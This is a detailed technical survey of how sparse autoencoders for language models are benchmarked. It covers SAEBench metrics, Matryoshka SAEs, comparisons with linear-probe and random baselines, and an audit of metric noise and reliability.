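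RAVEL tests whether latents separate the facts that a model knows about one thing. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, created it to compare interpretability methods of all kinds. Take a model that completes "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe" and "People in Paris speak" with "French". The researchers copy some latents' strengths from a text about Tokyo into the activation for "Paris". If those latents represent only the continent, the model should now answer "Asia" to the first prompt and still answer "French" to the second. The Cause score is the share of prompts about the chosen attribute on which the answer changes to Tokyo's. The Isolation score is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the answer stays the same. RAVEL averages the two:

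$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation})$$

If the reconstruction is perfect, copying every latent gives a Cause of 1 and an Isolation of 0, and copying none gives the reverse. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so only scores above 0.5 are evidence of separation. SAEBench chooses the latents by training a mask on 7,000 examples to maximise both scores at once. The attributes it uses are the country, continent and language of cities, and the birth country, field and gender of Nobel laureates. A supervised method that learns its own directions reached 0.87.

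A perfect score on RAVEL may be impossible. Country determines continent, so a model that places Paris in Japan can reasonably be expected to place it in Asia too, but RAVEL counts the change of continent as a failure of isolation. Huang and colleagues accept that a model may not store two attributes separately, and consider a failure to isolate them informative about the model.

SAEBench also changed the absorption measure to cover two cases that the original rate misses: words on which a letter's main latents fire too weakly, and words for which several latents share the absorbed direction. Let $p$ be the direction of the probe for a letter, with length one, and let $c_i = f_i\,(d_i \cdot p)$ be the amount of that direction that latent $i$ adds. A word can count only if the probe classifies it correctly and the main latents supply less of $p$ than the activation contains. Its score is then

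$$\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{others}} c_i}{\sum_{i \in \text{others}} c_i + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} c_i}$$

where "others" are the remaining latents with a positive $c_i$. If the main latent supplies 1 unit of "starts with S" on some word and other latents supply 3, the score for that word is 0.75. SAEBench averages this over all the words that the probe classifies correctly. The test version had counted a latent only if its similarity to the probe was at least 0.025 and it supplied at least 40% of the activation's component along $p$. The published version dropped both thresholds. It therefore catches more real absorption, but small chance overlaps between latents and the probe can also raise the score.

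### How Matryoshka SAEs work

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, appeared in the same month as the test version of SAEBench. They differ from other designs mainly in their training loss, which scores several reconstructions instead of one. The version for Gemma 2 2B in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* has 65,536 latents in a fixed order. It must reconstruct each activation five times, using only the first 2,048 latents, then the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720, and finally all of them. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the loss is

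$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2$$

plus a small term that keeps latents from going unused. A BatchTopK rule sets the average number of active latents. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, so training favours general features there. Latents in the last group contribute only to the full reconstruction and can be as specific as the data allow.

The example from the absorption proof shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the "starts with S" latent forms the inner subset by itself, and the "short" latent belongs only to the full SAE. With a degree of absorption $\delta$, the full reconstruction of "short" is still perfect, but the inner one is only $(1-\delta)f_1$, which leaves an error of $1 + \delta^2$. If the full SAE also has an L1 penalty with coefficient $\lambda$, the part of the average loss that depends on $\delta$ is

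$$p_{11}\,(\delta^2 - \lambda\delta)$$

where $p_{11}$ is the frequency of "short". This is lowest at $\delta = \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the best degree of absorption is 0.05, whereas in an ordinary SAE it is 1. The protection has limits. It works only if the general latent belongs to a smaller subset than the specific one, and the small subsets are prone to feature hedging.

Trained SAEs behaved as this calculation predicts. On artificial data with a hierarchy of 20 features, an ordinary SAE's general latents stopped firing whenever a more specific feature was present, while a Matryoshka SAE's kept firing. For a small model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and names like "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000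 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", and a general latent for female words that still fired on both names.

### Better on the tasks, worse on the frontier

For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, Gated, JumpReLU, p-annealing and Matryoshka. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and their L0 ranged from about 20 to 1,000. They were trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, using the same 500 million tokens in the same order. Earlier comparisons often mixed SAEs from different training runs, so differences in their scores could have come from many things besides design.

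At an L0 below 100, the designs had a clear order on the frontier. BatchTopK came first, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. Matryoshka ranked only fifth, but among the widest SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, at L0s between 40 and 200, it led on five of the eight metrics: absorption, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and sparse probing. Its lead in sparse probing was small, and Karvonen and colleagues describe it on their web page as only "near best" there.

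The Matryoshka paper compares the design with BatchTopK at an L0 of 40:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption score | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

Someone comparing the two by variance explained alone would have chosen BatchTopK, which explained two percentage points more variance but had much more absorption. Even that small advantage shrinks when the reconstructions are substituted into the model, since the two designs raised the model's loss by similar amounts at higher L0s.

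A Matryoshka SAE differs from a BatchTopK SAE only in its extra reconstructions, which use smaller subsets of the latents. Giving the smaller subsets less weight improved the model's loss after substitution to about the level of BatchTopK, but made absorption and SCR worse. Using three subsets instead of five had the same effect. With ten subsets, absorption improved slightly, but the scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability fell by much more. Within this family of SAEs, changes that improved the usual reconstruction score tended to make the latents worse at separating concepts. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of unrelated designs, which can differ in many ways at once.

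However, the two projects are not independent. Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda worked on both, and the Matryoshka paper takes most of its tests from SAEBench. A method that keeps general latents intact will do well on a suite that measures absorption directly and gives higher scores for complete concepts on several other metrics. A separate team, Korznikov and colleagues, confirmed at least the lead on absorption when they compared their own design with Matryoshka. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs also recovered true features best in artificial data, where no one has to choose which human concepts to test.

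Training a Matryoshka SAE with five subsets takes about 50% longer. On the chess model, where earlier researchers had scored latents against the pieces on the board, the Matryoshka design did no better than the others, and slightly worse at an L0 above 150. The paper suggests that such an L0 is too high for a model with only 512 dimensions. Another possible reason is that most statements about the board are equally specific, so there is little hierarchy for nested subsets to preserve. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting keeps early latents general but doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents appear in every training run or at every sparsity.

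### Wider SAEs and the separation of concepts

Gao and colleagues found that wider SAEs were generally better. SAEBench's results were more mixed. As width grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, loss recovered and automated interpretability improved for every design. But absorption became much worse for every design except Matryoshka, for which it worsened only slightly. SCR scores, averaged over L0s from 40 to 200, fell for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka.

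The difference probably comes from how each set of metrics is calculated. Probe loss uses the best latent in the whole SAE, so extra latents add candidates, and splitting a concept into many pieces does little harm to the score as long as one good piece remains. For SCR, researchers must remove the entire concept using a limited number of latents, which is harder when the concept is split.

The decline with width does not seem to arise only because 20 latents are a smaller share of a wide SAE than of a narrow one. When Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to 500 latents, most designs still got worse with width. ReLU was an exception, as its SCR scores rose when width increased from 16,000 to 65,000 latents, although they remained the lowest of all designs. Wide SAEs might also have scored worse because they needed more training, since all widths received the same amount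 of data. Most metrics had reached most of their final value after 50 million of the 500 million tokens, which counts against this explanation, but the researchers checked this in detail only for SAEs with 16,000 latents.

The pattern also holds in the Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained by another team and have up to a million latents. For both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, wider SAEs scored better on loss recovered and automated interpretability but worse on absorption, SCR and TPP. A researcher relying on the usual scores would therefore tend to choose the widest SAE available, which would often be the wrong choice for removing a concept with a few latents.

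The best L0 also depends on the task. A low L0 often makes latents easier to interpret. A high L0 improves reconstruction and scores on absorption, RAVEL and TPP. The best TPP and RAVEL scores came at an L0 above 400, well outside the range that most researchers use. Sparse probing and SCR often peaked at an intermediate L0. TPP and SCR disagree, which is odd because both measure the effect of removing a concept's latents. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a low L0 forces several concepts into each active latent, which would explain the TPP results but not why SCR differs. As a compromise, they recommend an L0 between 50 and 150.

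### Where the frontier and the tasks agree

ReLU SAEs, the oldest design, had the worst loss recovered, and every other design also beat them on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. Researchers had introduced TopK, BatchTopK, Gated, JumpReLU and p-annealing SAEs mostly because of their better frontiers, and all five also did better than ReLU on most of the tasks. Makelov and colleagues had seen the same pattern when they edited names in GPT-2 small. But the frontier was much less informative about how these five compare with one another. Their scores were hard to tell apart on many of the tasks, and where they differed, the order could be the reverse of their order on the frontier. For example, p-annealing SAEs beat Gated SAEs on absorption, although Gated SAEs had better loss recovered.

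ReLU SAEs had the worst tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction, but they were still competitive on two of the tasks. With 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200, they had the best sparse probing scores of any design when the classifier used a single latent. Sparse probing scores fall within a narrow range, so this lead may mean little. Their unlearning scores were also comparable to those of the other designs.

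The absorption result for ReLU SAEs also changed during the project. In the December 2024 test version, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and Karvonen and colleagues presented this as a case of the field adopting designs that improved the frontier but made absorption worse. After the team improved its training of ReLU SAEs, they had the most absorption of all the designs. The earlier ReLU SAEs had contained many dead latents, which never fire and so can't absorb anything. The early example of the frontier misleading researchers was therefore an artefact of poor training.

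The results also depend on the language model. In Pythia-160M, less than a tenth the size of Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka's advantage on SCR disappeared, even though the designs' relative reconstruction scores were much the same as in Gemma. Karvonen and colleagues think that small models represent concepts such as professions too weakly for these tests to work, and they base their conclusions mainly on Gemma. If they are right, the advantage should hold or grow in larger models. But they trained SAEs of all seven designs on only two models, at one layer each, so Gemma 2 2B could be the unusual case.

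### Necessary but not sufficient

Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the sparsity-reconstruction frontier is "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs. Their results support "not sufficient", since Matryoshka's place on the frontier doesn't predict its lead on the tasks. Matryoshka also shows that a better SAE need not have a better frontier, so "necessary" fits the data only in a weaker sense. An SAE has to reconstruct reasonably well to be useful at all, as ReLU's poor results suggest, but beyond that point small gains on the frontier are a poor guide to which design is better.

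SAEBench reports its eight metrics separately instead of combining them into one score. Users want different things, and someone who edits a model's behaviour may care little about how easily a person can describe each latent. The metrics also have different scales and amounts of noise, so any set of weights would be arbitrary. In the comparison at an L0 of 40, BatchTopK leads by 0.02 on variance explained and Matryoshka by 0.44 on absorption. Absorption would decide a simple average because its scores vary more, even though nobody had judged it more important.

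A single score would also be an easy target for optimisation. In a discussion of Karvonen and colleagues' announcement, Karvonen estimated that training six SAEs with 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B costs about one dollar, and expected SAE design to be a good early task for automated AI research. A program would propose changes to the loss and keep those that raise a score. Using several metrics makes it harder to score well by exploiting the flaws of any one, provided that the metrics are sound. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later judged benchmarks based on language models too noisy to tell improved designs apart.

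## Comparisons with simple and random baselines

SAEBench compares SAEs with other SAEs, so even the best design could be worse than a method that uses no SAE. Its scores are also hard to judge on their own. For example, a sparse probing accuracy of 0.72 means little if an SAE that had learned almost nothing would score 0.69.

Comparing SAEs with a simple alternative, such as a linear probe, shows whether they are useful. Comparing them with SAEs that have random parts, or with SAEs for an untrained language model, shows whether a metric can detect learning. Karvonen and colleagues used linear probes and a chess model with random weights as baselines, and other researchers later applied the same idea to language models in 2025 and 2026.

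### Probing on 113 data sets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs help train probes. If latents match concepts, a classifier that uses only a few latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data. They collected 113 data sets with yes-or-no labels, which later became the basis of a metric called sae-probes. The tasks include telling whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a name belongs to a basketball player and whether a sentence is grammatical.

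For each text, they took the activation at the last token in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on these activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. For the SAE probes, they fitted a logistic regression to 16 or 128 latents of a Gemma Scope SAE, chosen as in SAEBench's sparse probing. They scored every classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

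Anyone who tries many SAEs on each data set and reports the best test result will find some wins by luck. The team therefore chose methods as a practitioner would have to, before seeing the test data. They picked the method with the highest AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on the test data, once with only the ordinary methods available and once with SAE probes added. They measured the value of having SAEs as the difference between these two test AUCs.

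With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 data sets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. A wider choice can hurt because a method may do best on the validation data by chance. The team had not expected much here, since an ordinary probe needs little help when it has plenty of clean data. They therefore made the task harder in four ways:

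| Condition | What changed | Comparison | Effect of SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Ordinary methods with and without SAE probes | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | Ordinary methods with and without SAE probes | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No average gain |
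| Shifted data | Test texts translated or altered, on 8 data sets | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

The core results were similar for Llama 3.1 8B. One latent helps explain the failure on shifted data. It detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the team translated the texts into French. The latent does not fire on the French phrase at all, although its description, "mentions of living rooms", does not specify a language.

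### Advantages that disappeared with better baselines

In October 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a data set about biological weapons. The SAE probes used each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a text, and the baseline used the maximum of each activation coordinate. A latent's maximum can show whether a concept appears anywhere in the text. A coordinate's maximum is much less informative, because a concept usually corresponds to a combination of coordinates, whose maxima may come from different tokens.

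Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger baseline that learns which tokens to read. If $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, its output is

$$\sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

where training adjusts $q$, which selects the tokens, and $v$, which reads the concept from them. SAE probes on the last token had beaten the ordinary probes on 2.2% of data sets. Taking maxima over all tokens raised this to 19.6% in a test on 60 data sets, but it fell to 8.7% once the new baseline was available.

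An SAE latent also helped reveal wrong labels in CoLA, a standard data set of grammatical judgements, but logistic regression revealed many of them too when the team checked where it disagreed with the labels. The latent appeared to fire on ungrammatical sentences, including many that CoLA labels as grammatical. The team asked three language models to judge 1,000 CoLA sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was much more accurate than logistic regression. But the two had about the same accuracy overall, so the latent must have been less accurate on the correctly labelled sentences.

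In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that promising results for SAEs disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

The study also compared probes built on eight SAE designs, from the original ReLU SAE of 2023 to Matryoshka, at the same width on Gemma 2 2B. Newer designs did slightly better with 16 latents, but the trend was not statistically significant. Among the Gemma Scope SAEs, width hardly mattered, while a higher L0 gave better probes. Two years of work on better designs therefore brought little measurable benefit on this task. Kantamneni and Engels write that reconstruction loss "may not be a great proxy" for the tasks they care about.

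### Detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had developed Gated and JumpReLU SAEs and released Gemma Scope, reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs help detect prompts from users who want to cause harm. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both projects, so the two are not independent.

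The team used 4,046 training examples, with harmful and harmless requests from public data sets. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests. They also made harmless prompts that look harmful, such as questions about how many words a dangerous request contains. A further 3,850 examples came from other data sets and used jailbreaks and disguises that the probes had not seen in training. The team expected probes on a few latents to do well on these examples, because a dense probe can use any accidental pattern in the training data.

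A linear probe on the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B generalized better than probes on SAE latents. Its AUC was 1.0 on data like the training set and 0.999 on the shifted data. Single latents could not fit even the training set. Probes with about 20 latents were nearly perfect on data like the training set but clearly worse on the shifted data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

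The reconstructions had also lost relevant information. Linear probes trained on reconstructions instead of activations scored only about 0.002 lower on ordinary test data, but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the shifted data. A reconstruction that looks adequate for a task on ordinary test data can therefore be inadequate for the same task when the data change.

Smith and colleagues list several possible explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the concepts the model uses, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly. The SAEs may also have missed the relevant concepts or learned them in distorted form. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. This experiment's results and negative results from other teams, including AxBench's finding that prompting steers models better than SAEs do, led the team to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

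### DeepMind's advice on metrics

The team advises SAE researchers to "focus much less on hill-climbing on sparsity reconstruction trade-offs" and more on the faults that limit SAEs in practical tasks. It names Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example of such work.

It also criticises the usual practice of weighting every latent equally when averaging interpretability scores. Suppose an SAE for 2,304-dimensional activations has 16,384 latents, of which 2,304 fire on every token and reconstruct the activation but are not interpretable. The other 14,080 each detect one pair of words. Then 86% of the latents are interpretable, but if one word pair occurs at each token, more than 99.9% of the latents active on that token are uninterpretable. The team recommends weighting each latent by how often it fires.

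L0 does little to discourage latents that fire often, because one that fires on every token adds as much to L0 as 100 that each fire on 1% of tokens. Smith and colleagues tried a penalty that also grows with the square of a latent's firing frequency. It removed most latents that fired on more than about 10% of tokens, and the frequency-weighted interpretability score stayed about the same or improved. But reconstruction error rose slightly at a given L0, so the change looks worse on a plot of reconstruction error against L0. The team is unsure whether the penalty is an improvement, because it may just split each uninterpretable latent into several that fire less often.

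The team still considers SAEs useful for exploring data and investigating puzzling model behaviour. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best latents for separating harmless from harmful prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, and the team doubts it would have noticed this from linear probes alone. Fixing such faults in the dataset also helped the linear probes, so the final comparison somewhat understates what the SAEs contributed.

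### SAEs with random parts

A linear probe knows the concept it has to find, and an SAE does not. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, by the team that designed OrtSAE, removes this difference by comparing trained SAEs with SAEs that could learn less. The researchers made three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions are random and stay fixed, while the encoder learns normally.
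- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions are random and stay fixed, while the firing thresholds and the decoder learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder direction starts out random and can move, but its cosine similarity to its starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents. For the BatchTopK design at an L0 of 160, the average results over three runs were:

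| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing facts (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

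The paper's conclusion that the baselines match trained SAEs is too strong. The paper compares the trained SAE with whichever baseline does best on each test, and no single baseline does well on all of them. Chance is 0.5 for probing, and on RAVEL an SAE can score 0.5 without separating anything. Measured from 0.5, the frozen decoder achieves 87% of the trained SAE's gain on probing with one latent but 25% on RAVEL. Across designs, layers and models, trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing with one latent and 20 of 30 on RAVEL.

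We can learn very little from the RAVEL results for the other layer and model, because random SAEs can easily come close to trained ones that barely exceed 0.5. Trained BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.51 at layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and 0.53 at layer 16 of Llama 3 8B.

The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to $\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 0.6$ to any direction perpendicular to that point. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training can bring a latent much closer to a feature than chance would. Probing and automated interpretability depend only on when latents fire, which the encoder determines. Since the encoder is unrestricted, this baseline could do well on both by learning real features.

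Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces the maximum similarity to a perpendicular feature to 0.31. The RAVEL score then fell only to 0.68, and the score for probing with one latent only to 0.64. These tests seem to tolerate badly distorted decoder directions. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will also correlate with a labelled concept by chance, which probably explains much of the frozen encoder's success at probing.

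Variance explained was the only one of these scores on which trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons. Reconstruction therefore distinguished the two more consistently than the tests meant to replace it. But SAEs are trained directly on reconstruction error, so any restriction on training should make reconstruction worse, even if the latents match just as many concepts.

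### High variance explained with few features recovered

The artificial data with 3,200 features mentioned earlier come from the same paper. The activations have 100 dimensions, the feature directions are random, and an average of 20 features are active at a time. The researchers gave the SAEs the correct width and L0. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance, but a BatchTopK SAE had latents with a similarity above 0.8 to only three of the 3,200 features. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. With more realistic frequencies, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

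The features in these data are unusually crowded. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by 0.1, and the overlaps with 20 active features add up to about 0.45, compared with about 0.21 in SynthSAEBench. The encoder direction for an absent feature therefore often picks up almost half the signal of a present one. With 3,180 absent features, dozens will give a signal as strong as a typical present feature. The low recovery rates may therefore exaggerate the problem, although TopK's success shows that the feature directions could be found when all features were equally common.

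The researchers ran the same four designs on SynthSAEBench too. They measured recovery by finding each true feature's most similar latent and averaging the similarities. With an L0 of 20, the results were:

| Design | Variance explained | Average similarity to true features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 |

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* presents these figures as further evidence that high variance explained can hide poor recovery. The absolute values support this, but variance explained still ranks the four designs in the right order here. The order is nearly the same at an L0 of 100.

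Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found that Matryoshka recovered features best on this benchmark, even though it explained relatively little variance. The later team used a different recovery score and kept the training settings from its own artificial data, and those settings may not have suited Matryoshka. Whether the frontier ranks designs wrongly on artificial data therefore depends on how researchers train the designs and measure recovery.

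### SAEs for untrained language models

A different baseline randomises the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with its state before training, and with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In a control, they kept the trained weights but gave the model a new random vector at every token, so a word no longer had a consistent representation.

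The automated interpretability test was like SAEBench's, except that the language model judged highlighted tokens instead of whole texts. In many settings, latents from random models scored about as well as latents from trained ones, while the control scored close to chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of random and trained models about equally well. The gap in interpretability was larger for small models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in a one-layer model.

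An untrained model has learned nothing about language, so these latents cannot represent learned concepts. However, if the model gives each word a consistent vector, it preserves some structure from the text. Suppose its input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists a few active features and $D$ holds their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

When a random model transforms its input, the same few features stay active in new directions, so an SAE can still reconstruct the result sparsely. Latents from random models often fired on a single word, such as "trainers" or "small", which made them easy to explain. These latents may correctly describe the little that the random model does.

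This means that good sparse reconstruction and interpretable latents are not evidence that an SAE has found anything the model learned. Loss recovered can't be tested in the same way, because a random model's predictions are very poor with or without the SAE.

The team found a measure that does separate the two kinds of model. If $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of a latent's total activity in the texts that activate it most, the entropy is

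$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

The entropy of the tokens a latent fires on is 0 if it fires on only one token and 3 bits if it fires equally on eight. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models but not of random ones. Only trained models had many latents that fired on varied tokens and were still easy to explain. Heap and colleagues therefore criticise the use of average scores but do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. In the chess tests, SAEs for the trained model did far better than SAEs for the random one, so metrics based on concepts that the input doesn't directly reveal can distinguish trained models from random ones.

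### Replies and tasks that suit SAEs

The main published defence of SAEs comes from Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*. They point out that probing and steering start from a concept somebody has already chosen. A supervised method can look for exactly that concept in the whole activation, whereas an SAE's reconstruction has lost some information. They argue that SAEs are more useful for discovering concepts that nobody has specified in advance. For example, researchers have used SAEs to find which concepts in headlines predict how many readers engage with them, and which concepts a language model represents while adding numbers.

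This distinction fits most of the results, but SAEs should be compared with baselines for discovery too. Nobody had specified the faulty labels in CoLA in advance, and logistic regression also helped to find them. Sam Marks, first author on *Sparse Feature Circuits*, gives another example from an auditing game in which teams searched for a model's hidden goal. In that game, semantic search of the training data was a good alternative to SAEs.

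Marks also doubts that sparse probing is a valid test of SAEs, because even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better. The test assumes that a classifier using few concepts is more robust, which could be false however good the latents are. Kantamneni and colleagues concede this. Nanda replied that a small deficit would have been acceptable, but that the large gap on harmful intent implies that the SAEs did not find the right concepts. A commenter suggested that a fairer test would be predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request. The model's concept of harm may differ from the one in the labels, and an SAE should find the model's.

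SAEs have beaten baselines on a few tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues cite the task of stopping a model from using regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, in the code it writes. Switching off SAE latents worked better than the alternatives when there was little labelled data. Smith and colleagues consider this a niche case because the concept is simple and SAEs probably capture it easily.

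Marks sees more promise in tasks where the labels needed to isolate a concept don't exist. SHIFT, for example, needed no gender labels to correct the profession classifier, because a person chose which latents to remove. Later work showed that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it seemed, but still expects few other methods to work when the unwanted concept isn't tied to particular words.

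## Checking whether the task-based metrics are themselves reliable

Researchers adopted task-based metrics because an SAE's reconstruction score can improve while its latents get worse, but task scores can also be misleading. On some of SAEBench's tests, SAEs with random parts scored nearly as well as fully trained ones. In May 2026 David Chanin, who had helped build SAEBench, published an audit of the suite, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* It covers sparse probing, spurious correlation removal (SCR), targeted probe perturbation (TPP), automated interpretability, RAVEL and a newer metric called sae-probes.

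Sae-probes is a second version of sparse probing that uses the 113 data sets Kantamneni and colleagues collected, where the original uses five. It also sets the penalty on the classifier's weights by cross-validation, trying several strengths and keeping the one that works best on held-out training data.

### What a good metric should do

Chanin starts by listing five properties that a good metric should have:

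1. The score rises with the SAE's true quality wherever researchers know that quality, as in artificial data.
2. The score rises as an SAE trains.
3. Repeated evaluations of the same SAE give nearly the same score.
4. Differences between SAEs are much larger than the score's random movement between checkpoints of one training run.
5. The ranking of SAEs doesn't depend on arbitrary settings, such as how many latents the test removes.

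Steady scores and clear differences between SAEs don't show that a metric measures quality, because an arbitrary but repeatable calculation on the latents could produce both. Only a comparison with known features tests a metric's validity directly.

### Five evaluations of one SAE

To measure noise, Chanin ran the evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed. Any spread in the scores therefore came from the evaluation.

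| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Deviation as share of mean | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
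| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

The last column gives the smallest gap between two SAEs that a researcher should trust after evaluating each of them once. If a score has standard deviation $s$, the difference between two independent scores has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,s$. With a known $s$, a 95% test would multiply this by 1.96. Five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, so the test uses the larger factor 2.78, from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

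$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2}\,s \approx 3.93\,s$$

A gap of 0.02 between two SAEs is therefore convincing on sae-probes but not on the original sparse probing metric. Repeating the evaluation helps. By the audit's formula, averaging three runs of each SAE lowers the threshold to about $2.3s$, and averaging five lowers it to about $1.5s$. (The audit gives $1.6s$ and $1.0s$, which don't follow from its formula.)

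The percentages can exaggerate the differences between metrics, because dividing by a mean near zero makes any noise look large. For example, TPP at 50 latents and SCR at 500 have almost the same standard deviation. But TPP's noise does matter at 20 latents, the setting SAEBench uses for its main results. The mean score there was 0.045 and the minimum reliable difference is about 0.063, so a single run could not reliably distinguish this SAE from one that scored zero.

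RAVEL's score is steady because it averages two noisy scores that offset each other. Cause is the share of intended changes that succeed, and Isolation is the share of other answers that stay the same. Their standard deviations were 0.019 and 0.018, while that of their average was only 0.001. If the two had varied independently, it would have been about 0.013. Evidently one rose whenever the other fell, probably because each run reached a different trade-off between them.

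### Scores that fall during training

Chanin next trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and ran SAEBench on 28 checkpoints of each. Squared error, both probing metrics, automated interpretability and RAVEL's combined score improved steadily, but SCR and TPP fell during training for all four SAEs when 50 or more latents were removed. With 10 removed, TPP rose, but SCR still fell for the two BatchTopK SAEs. The steeper of those two declines was 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the part of the run the audit analysed.

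The audit concludes that SCR and TPP, with 500 latents removed, wrongly imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. The data don't establish this, because the trend lines start after the first 100 million training tokens and so don't cover an untrained SAE. In a separate test with 10 latents removed, an SAE with random weights scored about zero on SCR, while a trained one scored 0.21.

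A defender of SCR could also question whether more training always makes latents better. Training lowers the loss, and absorption is one way to lower it. If absorption grows during training, SCR should fall. The pattern at 10 latents fits this, since SCR fell for BatchTopK but not for Matryoshka, the design that resists absorption. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) provides some support, since its SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens often had less absorption than those trained on 500 million.

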